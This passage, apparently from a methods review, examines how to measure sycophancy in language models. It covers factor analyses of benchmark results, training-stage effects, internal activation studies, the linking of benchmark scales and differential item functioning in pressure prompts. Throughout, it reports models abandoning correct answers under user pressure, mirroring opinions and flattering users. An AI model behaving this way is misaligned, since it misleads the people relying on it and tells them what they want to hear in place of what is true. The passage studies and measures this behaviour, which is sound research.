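But the correlations don't match the yield rates in the same paper. When recalculated from the 16 models' rates, all 21 correlations are positive, ranging from about 0.45 to 0.95, and the correlation between mimicry and authority is 0.45 rather than the published −0.51. An earlier version of the paper reported different rates (GPT-4o averaged 57% instead of 36%), so the published correlations may come from older results. Unless Guo and colleagues explain the mismatch, the negative correlations are poor evidence for separate traits.

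The recalculated figures suggest a strong general factor, but the four models that specialise in medicine yielded often under every kind of pressure, which raises all the correlations. Without those four, the correlation between mimicry and authority drops to 0.29. Qwen2.5-VL-32B yielded on 76.2% of questions under authority and 24.6% under mimicry, while Claude 3 Opus yielded on 34.4% and 44.1%. Models may still share a general tendency to yield, but a single score per model would miss such reversals.

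### Three benchmarks during training

Another way to look for separate traits is to see whether training moves them together. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, the study that ran three sycophancy benchmarks on three small open models, Yang and colleagues also tested earlier checkpoints, saved copies of each model from different stages of training. A base model has only learned to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example replies to users. These are the sycophancy scores before and after fine-tuning:

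| | SycEval | Opinion questions | ELEPHANT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% → 53.4% | 71.4% → 91.8% | 41.2% → 76.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% → 60.5% | 71.6% → 79.6% | 52.9% → 83.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% → 50.9% | 72.1% → 84.8% | 47.5% → 74.5% |

In all three families, the models became less likely to abandon correct answers but more likely to mirror opinions and give overly supportive advice. If the three benchmarks measured one trait equally well at both stages, their scores would have moved in the same direction.

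They may not measure it equally well, because base models aren't trained for conversation and often produce malformed replies, which the researchers had to filter out. SmolLM3's SycEval score was only 24.5% after an intermediate training stage, and fine-tuning then more than doubled it, so for this model the fall in the table happened before fine-tuning. Most of the rise on ELEPHANT came from validating feelings and avoiding direct guidance, while acceptance of the user's framing changed little. Fine-tuning may have taught the models a warmer style without making them more willing to abandon a sound judgement.

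The effects of later training look more like changes in one trait. From fine-tuning to the final version, OLMo's scores rose on all three benchmarks, by 2.9 to 13.9 percentage points, and SmolLM3's fell on all three, by 0.1 to 10.8 points. Tülu's scores moved in different directions. This is weak evidence, because there are only three families and some of the changes are tiny.

The same study has more direct evidence of a shared component. Yang and colleagues measured the average difference in each model's internal activity between giving the sycophantic answer to an opinion question and giving the other answer. They then added this difference to the model's activity while it responded to 20 open-ended prompts containing plausible but misguided beliefs. On a 100-point scale, a judge's sycophancy ratings rose from 23.0 to 49.5 for SmolLM3 and from 21.5 to 41.8 for Tülu, but only from 27.2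 to 28.0 for OLMo. Mirroring an opinion and going along with a mistaken belief therefore seem to share an internal component in at least two of the models.

### Separate pathways inside one model

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, looked instead for differences between kinds of sycophancy inside the model. They gave the language model Gemma-2 948 situations involving social pressure, each with four system prompts. One prompt was neutral, and the others described personas that agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. A judge that saw only the replies classified them correctly 57.8% of the time. A linear classifier that used the model's internal activity distinguished the personas perfectly from layer 14 onwards.

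The perfect score is unsurprising, because different system prompts could easily leave different internal traces. In a harder test that removed the personas and suggested a motive only through the situation, the classifier still scored 96.7%. But the three modes shared a dominant internal direction and used largely the same attention heads, the components that carry information between words. Removing the directions specific to each mode changed the model's output by less than 7%.

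Ye and colleagues cite work by Vennemeyer and colleagues, who found that sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise are separable inside a model and can be turned up or down independently. Both findings concern how a model produces its replies, whereas factor analysis counts the ways in which models differ from one another. A person's legs have separate muscles and nerves, but people with long left legs almost always have long right ones, so leg length varies along one dimension. Separate pathways for sycophancy could likewise strengthen and weaken together across language models. The two findings show that training could change one kind of sycophancy alone, but not that developers' training has done so.

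### When people rate the replies

The most complete factor analysis of sycophancy itself uses human ratings. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) developed a questionnaire in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* by having 877 people across three studies read a conversation between a user and a chatbot and rate the chatbot. The final questionnaire has eight statements in three groups: uncritical agreement (for example, "Supported A's viewpoint"), obsequiousness ("Showed excessive flattery") and excitement ("Appeared excited to engage with A").

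In the third study, with 295 participants, a single factor fitted significantly worse than three correlated factors. But the correlations between the three were moderate, from 0.44 to 0.58, and a general factor accounted for an estimated 61% of the variance in total scores, compared with 70% in the second study. A single trait is therefore not enough to describe the results, but the three facets have enough in common for an overall score to be meaningful.

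These factors describe how people perceive replies and may not match how language models differ. The chatbot was following instructions to either flatter or challenge the user, which would push scores on all three facets in the same direction and strengthen the general factor. The statements about agreement also do not cover whether the user was right, so a chatbot can score high on uncritical agreement by agreeing with a user who is correct.

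Similar wording can also make items look as if they measure a small extra trait. On this scale, "Disagreed with A's points" and "Questioned A's assumptions" are similarly worded and both reverse-scored, and their ratings were more strongly correlated than their shared factor could explain. Allowing for this extra correlation improved the CFI from 0.94 to 0.97.

Language-model judges can have the opposite effect, making distinct traits look like one. Human raters scored the flattering and challenging chatbots only about 0.4 points apart on excitement, on the five-point scale. When Rehani and colleagues had three language models rate a larger set of the same kind of conversations, the difference was 1.9 to 2.2 points. The language models may have formed an overall impression of sycophancy and applied it to every statement.

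### Several traits, different methods or too few models

Much of the evidence comes from so few language models that any one result could plausibly be due to chance. If the true correlation between resistance to two kinds of pressure is 0.5, a sample of 10 language models will usually show a correlation between about −0.2 and 0.9. With 16 the range is about 0 to 0.8, and with 134 it is about 0.35 to 0.6. These calculations treat the language models as independent, but versions from the same developer often behave alike, so the real uncertainty is larger.

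Chance can't easily explain everything, though. Huang and Zhang ranked only ten language models, but GPT-5 mini was far more sensitive to an asserted opinion than to a mere dispute, while the reverse was true of Claude Haiku 4.5. At least for these two messages, some language models seem to differ in which one affects them more, as well as in how sensitive they are overall.

It is harder to tell whether such differences reflect separate traits or the methods used to measure them. SycEval, ELEPHANT and Syco-bench differ in their questions, number of turns, scoring and judges as well as in the behaviour they target. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed separating the two effects by measuring each trait with several methods and comparing the correlations. Sycophancy researchers could apply disputes, assertions, flattery and emotional appeals to the same questions,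 once with multiple-choice answers and once with free-form answers that a judge grades. If resistance to flattery in one format predicts resistance to flattery in the other better than it predicts resistance to disputes, flattery probably involves a trait of its own. If scores depend mostly on the format, the apparent differences between traits come largely from the measurement method.

Sycophancy in the broad sense is most plausibly several traits, because warmth, praise and giving up a correct answer differ in content, and fine-tuning appears to change them differently. When a language model is pressured to give up an answer that it gets right without pressure, the evidence fits one general tendency to yield plus smaller differences between kinds of pressure about as well as it fits several separate traits. Factor analysis can't find a trait that no benchmark measures, and existing research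 covers the kinds of sycophancy unevenly. Of the 70 papers that Ye and colleagues reviewed, 44 studied language models that openly give in to a user's factual error, while only one studied replies that subtly defer to the user's supposed competence.

### What to report

A single score can combine results that cancel out. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ranked language models by their average score on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, then tested how well 25 well-chosen items could reproduce that ranking. The correlation was 0.79, and it rose to 0.96 when they reversed OR-Bench-Hard so that all three scores measured strictness in the same direction. A pressure benchmark would have the same problem if it averaged items on which the user is wrong with items on which the user is right, because a stubborn model's gains on the first set would offset its losses on the second.

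A profile gives each kind of pressure its own score, so readers can see whether a language model withstands disputes but not assertions. But each score rests on fewer items, and a profile with 13 entries would contain many differences that are just noise. In 2008, the statistician Shelby Haberman proposed that an educational subscore is worth reporting only if it estimates a person's true standing on that part of the test better than the total score does. By this standard, a separate flattery score is useful only if it is reliable enough and distinct enough from overall resistance.

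A bifactor model combines the two approaches. Every item depends on a general trait and on one specific trait for its kind of pressure:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a₉θ₉ + aₛθₛ + d

Here the subscript g marks the general trait and s the specific one. A language model could then have high general resistance and a particular weakness to authority. This structure would fit the mixed evidence on sycophancy, but estimating it requires testing many language models under every kind of pressure, and the meaning of the general trait depends on which kinds the researchers included. If half the items are disputes, general resistance will mostly mean resistance to disputes.

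No published pressure dataset described here is large and varied enough to support a bifactor model with confidence. For now, a short profile is the better choice, with separate scores for disputes, asserted answers and appeals to break a rule. The profile should also separate flips from deference on questions the model can't answer. Praise and emotional warmth belong on a separate scale. Researchers who also want a single number can average the profile scores using stated weights and check whether the ranking holds under other reasonable weights.

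## Linking separate benchmarks to one scale

Even with a separate score for each kind of pressure, models can be compared only within one benchmark, because separately fitted scales have unrelated zero points. Linking converts one scale to another using models or items that the benchmarks share. Researchers have linked capability benchmarks using hundreds of models. Nobody appears to have published a link between sycophancy or manipulation benchmarks, so applying these methods to them is an extrapolation from capability benchmarks.

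### Why the zero and the unit are arbitrary

The 2PL model predicts each response from a(θ − b). The zero of its scale is arbitrary, as in the Rasch model, and so is the unit, because doubling every θ and b while halving every a leaves that product unchanged. In general, a researcher can pick any number B and any positive number A and replace the estimates with these:

θ′ = Aθ + B

b′ = Ab + B

a′ = a / A

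The new values predict exactly the same responses as the old ones, so the researcher can't use the data to choose between them and has to set the zero and the unit by convention. The usual convention gives the tested models an average resistance of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Zero is then the average for the models in that study, so two studies' zeros could be far apart if one tests mostly frontier models and the other mostly small open ones.

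In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fixed their scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. They measured everything else relative to it.

If one benchmark's items separate models more sharply than the other's, a logit is a different unit on each benchmark. This difference doesn't appear in the Rasch model, which sets every discrimination to 1 and so seems to leave only the zero to choose.

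### Linking through shared models

Exam boards can rarely ask the same people to sit every version of a test. Weber, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *The stability of IRT parameters under several test equating conditions*, explain that people tire, drop out or start answering at random, and that they improve with practice. Exam boards therefore usually put some of the same questions in each version. A language model doesn't get tired or remember earlier conversations, so researchers can give every model every item of both benchmarks, if they can afford it and the models are still available.

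*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) divided its pool of items into subsets of at least 100 and fitted each one separately, because fitting the whole pool at once would have needed too much computation. Every model had answered every item, so the study could use the models to link the subsets.

Suppose the same models take benchmarks X and Y. Their resistances average 0 with a standard deviation of 1 on X, and 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.8 on Y. The conversion should make the two averages and the two standard deviations match:

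A = 1 / 0.8 = 1.25

B = 0 − 1.25 × 0.5 = −0.625

X = 1.25Y − 0.625

An item with a difficulty of 1.3 on Y therefore has a difficulty of 1.0 on X. Its discrimination must be divided by 1.25, from 1.5 to 1.2. A language model at 1.7 on Y is at 1.5 on X. The model's chance of holding on that item is 65% on either scale, because 1.5 × (1.7 − 1.3) and 1.2 × (1.5 − 1.0) both equal 0.6.

This is called the mean-sigma method, and it needs a fair number of shared models. If resistance on the two benchmarks correlates at 0.8, ten shared models give a standard error of about 0.2 standard deviations for the shift and about 20% for the ratio of the spreads. With 100 models, these errors fall to about 0.06 standard deviations and 6%. These figures treat the models as independent, so the errors would be larger if some models came from the same family.

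A subtler error arises because many programs pull uncertain estimates towards the average, which makes models look more alike than they are on a short or noisy benchmark. If the estimates have a reliability of 0.9 on X and 0.6 on Y, this alone makes A about 22% too large. A researcher can avoid this by estimating the spread of the underlying trait directly, or by fitting both benchmarks together.

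### Linking through shared items

Shared items can link benchmarks that tested entirely different models, for example because developers have retired the older models. An item is shared only if the question, the pressure and the scoring rule all match, so an appeal to consensus can't serve as an anchor between two benchmarks that attach it to different questions.

*Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) has messages suited to building anchor items. In its first study, the user says the model's answer is wrong, adds one clause containing the persuasion technique, and asks the model to change to a particular answer. Nearly all the messages have the same wording apart from that clause. The messages contain no reasoning, facts or numbers, and they read naturally whether the proposed answer is right or wrong. Four people rated how much pressure each message applied, and the reliability of their average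 rating was 0.966. This shows that people agree about the strength of the messages, but models may order them differently. The pushes in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, by Yang and colleagues, would also work as anchors because every model gets the same wording.

With shared items, the mean-sigma method matches the average and spread of the anchors' difficulties instead of the models' resistances. An anchor with low discrimination can distort the link. Its curve is nearly flat, so the data barely constrain its difficulty, and the estimate may be extreme.

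Martha Stocking and Frederic Lord proposed a more robust method in 1983. For any resistance θ, adding up the anchors' response curves gives the number of anchors on which a model should hold. The method chooses A and B to bring the totals from the two benchmarks as close together as possible:

minimise the sum over θ of [T₁(θ) − T₂(θ)]²

T₁ is the expected total according to benchmark X's estimates, and T₂ is the expected total according to Y's estimates after conversion. If an item's curve is nearly flat, an extreme difficulty estimate hardly changes the total, so it does little harm to the link between the scales. Tomokazu Haebara's method, published in 1980, compares the curves item by item instead of adding them up first.

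In the simulations by Weber and colleagues, estimated and true abilities correlated at 0.81 with the mean-sigma method, 0.87 with the Stocking-Lord method and 0.88 with Haebara's. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) tracks uncertainty by repeating a curve-based link for many plausible sets of item parameters, giving more weight to anchors with more responses. This produces a range of values for A and B, which carries over into every converted score.

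### How few test-takers are too few

Weber and colleagues simulated three tests linked in a chain by shared items, with a different group of people taking each test. They varied the size of the groups, the length of the tests, the share of anchors and the chance of guessing correctly. These are the average correlations between true and estimated values:

| People per test | Discrimination | Difficulty | Ability |
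|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| 50 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.47 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| 500 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.92 |

The correlations overstate the accuracy of the results for 100 people. With that many people, the typical (root mean square) error in the difficulty estimates was 3.53, while the true difficulties had a standard deviation of 1. With 500 people, the error was 0.53. Weber and colleagues conclude that 25 or 50 people are too few and that 100 may be enough when little depends on the result.

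Most sycophancy studies have tested around ten models, fewer than the smallest group in the simulation. Their position is slightly better than the table suggests, because giving both benchmarks to the same models removes the group differences that the simulation had to adjust for, and priors like those of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues limit extreme estimates. But neither remedy gives good estimates for items that only ten models have answered.

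The number of anchors matters too. Weber and colleagues cite a 1988 study in which sets of 10 to 30 anchors linked tests well but a set of five did not. They also found that anchors with high discrimination improved the results. However, choosing only the most discriminating items could leave much of the scale without anchors, because those items may all have similar difficulties.

### Fitting everything at once

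Researchers can also skip the conversion by using joint calibration, which fits a single item response model to both benchmarks. They put all the results in one table, leaving gaps where a model wasn't tested on an item. This works if shared models or items connect every part of the table, directly or indirectly.

Kang (2026) simulated such tables in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* to compare the 2PL model with simple averages. In one scenario, eight imaginary security products faced six kinds of attack whose difficulties spanned 3.5 logits, and a third of the combinations were missing. One weak product faced only easy attacks, and the best one faced mostly hard ones. Ranking the products by average success gave a correlation of only 0.809 with the true ranking. The 2PL model's average correlation with the true ranking was at least 0.996 in all four scenarios.

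A weaker system can look better because it took an easier benchmark, and in Kang's simulation the 2PL model almost completely avoided this error. But Kang generated the data from the 2PL model, with 200 to 1,000 trials for every combination tested, so the simulation couldn't show what happens when the equation is wrong or the data are sparse. In the one scenario with no missing data, simple averages also ranked every system correctly, so researchers may not need item response theory just to rank systems if every system takes every pressure item.

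The largest real example comes from Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. They put 179 models and 38 capability benchmarks on one scale using 1,324 published or internal scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Their equation has the same form as the 2PL model:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is the logistic function, and the difficulty and slope describe a whole benchmark rather than a single item. The researchers excluded models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because those models provided too little overlap to link the benchmarks.

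For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the equation explained an average of 81% of the variance in scores. It was fitted to these same scores, so predicting new data is a better test of the scale. Ho and colleagues compared the capability scale with models' time horizons, which are based on how long people take to do the tasks a model can complete. On models held out for validation, the scale explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon, while GPQA Diamond, a single benchmark of difficult science questions, explained 75%.

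A single number did not capture some patterns. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that requires understanding images. The method also gives every benchmark score equal weight, so splitting a benchmark in two would double its influence. Fitting individual items would avoid this, but the items in many benchmarks aren't public.

### Keeping the scale as benchmarks change

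When a benchmark keeps growing, joint calibration changes all the estimates with every new batch of items, so a model's published resistance can change even though nobody has retested it. *Growing Pains* (Habba, Itzhak and colleagues) avoids this by fixing the parameters of the anchors. Reference models answer the old anchors and the new items, and the fit estimates only the new items' parameters. The researchers then choose anchors from the new items and fix those as well.

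They tested this on six datasets from the Open LLM Leaderboard with 395 language models, and on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, with 428. With 100 anchors per dataset, their response model, which has several traits, predicted a language model's score on a full dataset to within 2 to 3 percentage points. On the leaderboard datasets, the predicted and actual rankings correlated at 0.94, the same as with joint calibration and slightly better than the 0.91 from averaging 100 random questions. With 50 questions per MMLU subject, averaging random questions did as well as either calibration method.

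Anchor items predicted scores much better when they were chosen to cover the range of difficulty and discrimination than when they were simply the most discriminating items. On the leaderboard data, predictions were unstable with 25 reference models and became reliable with about 100.

These results show that a small set of anchors can replace a full benchmark. They don't test whether one benchmark predicts another, because each model's ability was estimated partly from its answers to anchors from the dataset whose score was being predicted.

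Fixed anchors also need to cover the top of the scale. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) generates new items when a model falls outside the range of its anchor bank. It looks for items that the model passes about half the time, then uses a reference panel of models to place them on the existing scale. A pressure benchmark could do the same for models that resist all of its existing items. But the anchors may stop working as models change, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that future models will need their own calibration and validation.

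### A link between tests of different things

The mean-sigma formula will link any two tests, even if they have nothing in common. By this formula, the eight safety scales of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues are already roughly linked, because the same models took every benchmark and the fit gives each scale a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. But the scale for refusing harmful requests correlates negatively with the scale for answering harmless ones, so a score of 1 on the first describes a very different model from a score of 1 on the second.

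The fine-tuned models in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, by Yang and colleagues, provide an example from sycophancy. Matching the averages and spreads of their yield rates on SycEval and the opinion questions gives this conversion:

SycEval rate = 0.81 × opinion rate − 14.6

OLMo 3 7B yielded least often of the three models on the opinion questions but most often on SycEval. The conversion formula predicts a SycEval rate of 50% for it, and the actual rate was 60.5%. For SmolLM3 3B, the formula predicts 60%, and the actual rate was 53.4%. Three models are enough to produce a precise-looking formula but too few to show whether the two tests measure the same trait.

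How useful a conversion is depends on how strongly the two sets of resistances correlate. If they correlate at r, the typical error in a converted score, measured in standard deviations, is:

error = √(2(1 − r))

At r = 0.9 the error is 0.45. At r = 0.5 it is 1, which is no better than guessing the average for every model. At r = 0.3, the upper limit that Çelebi and colleagues report for the subtests of Syco-bench, it is 1.18, so converting scores between benchmarks that correlate this weakly is less accurate than guessing the average.

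### Checking a link

A link should change little when the anchors change. Researchers can test this by calculating the link separately from each half of the shared models, or by leaving out one developer's models at a time. They can do the same with shared items after screening them for differential item functioning. Using a response model to choose the anchors for its own scale is somewhat circular, so *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) checked its anchors with two tests that don't depend on such a scale.

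Even a stable link may not settle close comparisons. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, rescored models on subsets of five capability benchmarks, choosing the items that behaved most similarly across model families. The overall rankings hardly changed. But on four of the benchmarks, 31% to 47% of the model pairs that had been within one percentage point of each other swapped places, compared with 11% to 25% on random subsets of the same size.

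A harder test is whether one benchmark predicts results on the other. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* that this kind of prediction is the right standard for judging a benchmarking method. To test a link, researchers should hide all of a model's replies on benchmark Y, estimate the model's resistance from benchmark X, and predict the hidden replies. Hiding only a few random replies makes the test too easy, because the model's other replies on Y would show how it behaves there. The predictions should at least be more accurate than those made from each item's average hold rate among the other models.

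### What exists for pressure benchmarks

Several studies have run more than one sycophancy benchmark on the same models, so their results could be used to link the benchmarks' scales. *Don't Blame The Preferences* used three benchmarks. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) used ELEPHANT, the debates from SYCON-Bench, and SycophancyEval, which includes a test of whether a model drops a correct answer when the user asks "Are you sure?" Both studies report the results side by side without converting them to one scale. Pulipaka and colleagues rescored SycEval conversations and compared two ways of scoring them, but didn't link two scales.

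The method of Ho and colleagues needs only published rates, so someone could apply it to sycophancy benchmarks today. The difficulty is having too few models. Three models on three benchmarks provide nine scores, and the equation has seven free parameters after the zero and unit of the scale are fixed, so it would fit almost any set of scores.

Linking individual items requires the models' replies. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that publishing them should be the default, and introduces OpenEval, a repository of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. Each record keeps the original question separate from the text the model received, and includes the model's configuration. A record can also hold several scores for one response, so a pressure study could store the benchmark's original label next to a label from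 a common judge.

### A design for two pressure benchmarks

SycEval and the factual questions in SPINE are good candidates for a first link. Both have checkable answers, and both can apply pressure after the model has given the right one. They differ in that SycEval's objections are scripted and SPINE's simulated user adapts to the model. A study could proceed as follows:

1. Choose about 100 models from as many developers as possible and record their exact versions, system prompts and settings. Include many open-weight models, since anyone can store and rerun them. For models behind an API, repeat a fixed set of items at the end to check that the developer hasn't changed the model.
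2. Ask every question several times without pressure, and leave a cell empty if the model doesn't reliably know the answer. Include a neutral request to double-check.
3. Give every model 200 SycEval questions with objections after the answer, and SPINE's 100 factual questions with five turns of pressure. Use one frozen version of SPINE's simulated user.
4. Swap the pressure for 50 questions from each benchmark, so that SPINE's user argues about SycEval questions and SycEval's objections follow SPINE questions.
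5. Have one version of one judge label every reply under one rule, and have people grade a random sample from both benchmarks.
6. Fit each benchmark separately and link them through the shared models. Then fit both together, once with one trait and once with two, and compare the results.
7. Publish every message, reply, label and empty cell, along with the item parameters and the uncertainty in A and B.

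The swap in step 4 separates the difficulty of the questions from the strength of the pressure. Without it, researchers could tell that SPINE items are harder, but not whether the simulated user is the reason.

Using the same judge for both benchmarks matters for a similar reason. If a stricter judge graded only SPINE, the link through shared models would absorb a constant difference in severity. Comparisons between models would still be valid, but not comparisons between the two kinds of pressure. A judge that is stricter with some models' writing styles would distort both comparisons.

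The researchers should set the pass criteria before they see the data. For example, they could require that conversions estimated from two random halves of the models differ by less than 0.4 across the range from −1 to 1 on the common scale. With 50 models in each half and a correlation of 0.8 between the benchmarks, chance alone would rarely produce a larger difference. They should also hold out the SPINE replies of one developer's models at a time and predict them from SycEval. If a model's plain SycEval yield rate predicts them just as well, the response model adds little for models that take the full benchmark, though it could still help with those that take only part of it.

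If the link passes, about 30 items from each benchmark, spread across the range of difficulty, can serve as fixed anchors for later models. The researchers should keep some of these items unpublished, because a developer could train on the public ones. If the link fails, they should still publish the data and report two separate scores.

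## Prompts that work differently on different model families: differential item functioning

An item is a sound anchor only if it has no differential item functioning (DIF), meaning that models with the same resistance have the same chance of holding on it, whichever group they belong to. Suppose a fabricated citation has a difficulty of 0 for one developer's models and 1 for another's, and a discrimination of 1 for both. At a resistance of 0.5, the first developer's models hold 62% of the time and the second's hold 38%.

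The same two percentages can also come from a real difference in resistance, which psychometricians call "impact". If the citation has a difficulty of 0.5 for all models, those with a resistance of 1 hold 62% of the time and those with a resistance of 0 hold 38%. Wallin and Huang (2026) point out in *Differential Item Functioning* that equal hold rates don't rule out DIF either. A family's greater resistance can hide that an item is harder for it.

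Nobody appears to have tested a sycophancy or manipulation benchmark for differential item functioning (DIF) between model families. The direct evidence of DIF comes from capability and safety benchmarks, and an audit of SycEval's prompts suggests how it could arise under pressure.

### Uniform and non-uniform DIF

To describe DIF, the 2PL model needs two extra terms. Let g be 0 for models in a reference family and 1 for models in a second family:

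ln(P / (1 − P)) = aθ + d + g(δ + γθ)

As before, d = −ab, so a higher d means an easier item. At a resistance of θ, the second family's log odds of holding differ from the reference family's by δ + γθ. If δ and γ are both zero, the item has no DIF. If only δ is nonzero, the gap in logits is the same at every resistance, which is uniform DIF. If γ is nonzero, the gap changes with resistance, which is non-uniform DIF.

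With a = 1 and d = 0, the chances of holding are:

| Resistance | Reference family | Second family, uniform DIF (δ = −1, γ = 0) | Second family, non-uniform DIF (δ = 0, γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 12% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 38% | 73% |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 98% |

With uniform DIF, the item is one logit harder for the second family at every ability level, although the gap in percentage points is widest where pass rates are near 50%. With non-uniform DIF, the item is harder for the second family's weaker models and easier for its stronger ones, so an average over the whole family could show almost no difference.

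### Three tests for DIF

The Mantel-Haenszel test sorts models into bands of similar resistance and compares the two families within each band. It combines the bands into a single odds ratio:

α = Σ(R₁F₀ / N) / Σ(F₁R₀ / N)

R₁ and R₀ are the numbers of reference-family models in a band that hold and yield, F₁ and F₀ are the same counts for the second family, and N is the band's total. Suppose each family has 40 models:

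| | Reference family | Second family |
|---|---|---|
| Low-resistance band | 8 hold, 12 yield | 4 hold, 16 yield |
| High-resistance band | 16 hold, 4 yield | 12 hold, 8 yield |

The formula gives α = (3.2 + 3.2) / (1.2 + 1.2) = 2.67. The natural logarithm of 2.67 is 0.98, so the item is about one logit harder for the second family. Educational testers multiply this logarithm by −2.35, which gives −2.3 here. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (Maeda and Lu, 2025) gives the usual classes. DIF is large if the absolute value of the result is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1, and negligible if the result isn't significantly different from zero. The standard error of ln α is about 0.5 logits, so the result here falls just short of significance at the 5% level and the item's DIF would count as negligible. Even with 40 models per family, a study could easily miss a shift of a whole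 logit. The method also averages over the bands, so it can miss non-uniform DIF.

Logistic regression can detect both kinds of DIF:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁θ + β₂g + β₃gθ

A test of β₂ checks for uniform DIF, and a test of β₃ checks for non-uniform DIF. In practice, θ is often just the total score. Scott, Fayers and colleagues (2010), in *Differential item functioning (DIF) analyses of health-related quality of life instruments*, suggest at least 200 respondents per group as a rule of thumb. They also show that the verdict can depend heavily on which convention is used. Two published rules judge the size of DIF by how much the group terms add to R², but their thresholds for moderate DIF are 0.13 and 0.035.

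The likelihood-ratio test fits an item response model twice. The restricted version gives the item the same parameters in both families, and the free version lets them differ. The test statistic is:

2 × (ln L(free) − ln L(restricted))

For a 2PL item with two freed parameters, a value above 5.99 is significant at the 5% level. *Dimensionality and scale properties of the Edinburgh Depression Scale (EDS)* used this test to check whether the items in a depression questionnaire worked the same way for men and women. If a benchmark has 200 items and none has DIF, any of these tests will flag about ten at the 5% level, so researchers need a stricter threshold or a second set of models to confirm the flags.

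### The circular search for clean items

All three tests need a measure of resistance that DIF hasn't distorted, and that measure normally comes from the benchmark's own items. *A New Stopping Criterion for Rasch Trees* notes that a total score is a good basis for matching only if no item has DIF or the effects cancel out, and calls both unlikely.

Item response models avoid the total score, but they need anchors, items assumed to be equally hard for both families, to put the families on one scale. Wallin and Huang give an example of a bad anchor. Three of five Rasch items work identically in two groups, and the other two are easier for the second group by 0.6 and 0.8 logits. If the last item is the anchor, it appears to have no DIF. The three sound items then appear 0.8 logits harder for the second group, the fourth item appears 0.2 logits harder, and the group's average on the trait appears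 0.8 logits higher. Both descriptions predict the same responses, so collecting more responses can't show which is right.

Purification is the usual remedy. The analyst starts with all the items as anchors, tests each one, removes those with DIF, re-estimates resistance from the rest, and repeats until the anchor set stops changing. This is circular, because the current anchors determine which items appear to have DIF, and those results determine the next anchors. *DIF Statistical Inference Without Knowing Anchoring Items* notes that purification relies on a reasonably large set of items being free of DIF, and the anchor set may still be wrong after it stops changing.

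Another approach chooses the scale that minimizes the sum of the absolute shifts. In a Rasch model, this puts the zero at the median shift. The median in the example is 0, so the method finds the right answer. But if one of the three sound items were also 0.6 logits easier for the second group, the median would be 0.6, and the two remaining sound items would look faulty.

A pressure benchmark could have this problem if one developer had trained its models against most of the common objections. The models would appear highly resistant in general, so the few unfamiliar objections would look unusually hard for them. Purification would then remove the items that best showed how the models behave without special preparation.

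Under the Rasch model, an analyst can test without anchors whether the difficulty gap between two items is the same in both families, because the gap doesn't depend on where each family's zero lies. If the gap differs, at least one of the two items has DIF, though the test can't show which. Two versions of a question that differ only in wording are a natural pair to test.

### Two confounds in SycEval's prompts

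Gupta and colleagues compared pairs of this kind in their audit of SycEval. In the original benchmark, models gave in on mathematics questions 61.75% of the time when the objection came before the answer and 56.52% when it came afterwards. The difference on medical questions wasn't significant. The published explanation is timing, but the prompts also differ in what the objection states. An objection that comes before the answer has to say which answer the user believes, whereas at the two weakest of SycEval's four levels of objection strength, one that comes afterwards only tells the model that it is wrong.

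Gupta and colleagues added the missing condition, an objection that comes after the answer and names the one the user believes. They measured the follow rate, the share of replies that match the user's answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. These are the changes in percentage points:

| | Naming an answer | Objecting before the model answers, with naming controlled | Both together, as in SycEval |
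|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, multiple choice | +45.7 | −14.3 | +31.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | +48.9 | −33.1 | +15.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | +14.1 | +20.2 | +34.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, free-form | +26.8 | −14.4 | +12.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, free-form | +15.1 | +5.7 (not significant) | +20.8 |

SycEval's design would show early objections to be more effective in all five conditions, but the effect of timing reverses in three of them when naming an answer is controlled for. The free-form figures average over all four objection strengths. At the weakest strength, naming an answer raised Llama's follow rate by 49.5 points, the largest effect in the audit. At the two strongest, where both versions already name an answer, the difference was small and not significant. Gupta and colleagues don't estimate how much of the published gap is due to naming, because they tested small open models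 and SycEval tested proprietary ones.

Part of the naming effect may come from how the follow rate is defined. When the user names no answer, a model that gives in can switch to some other option, which doesn't count as following.

The follow rate also includes corrections. Qwen2.5-3B gave up 18.5% of its correct multiple-choice answers when the objection did not name an answer and 43.5% when it did. For Llama, the rates were 29.3% and 59.2%. For Qwen3-4B, they were 2.0% and 1.0%, so its naming effect came entirely from questions it had first answered incorrectly. If the score records only whether a model keeps a correct answer, naming an answer makes the objection about 1.2 logits harder for Qwen2.5-3B and Llama and apparently no harder for Qwen3-4B, although Qwen3-4B's rates are too close to zero for a good comparison.

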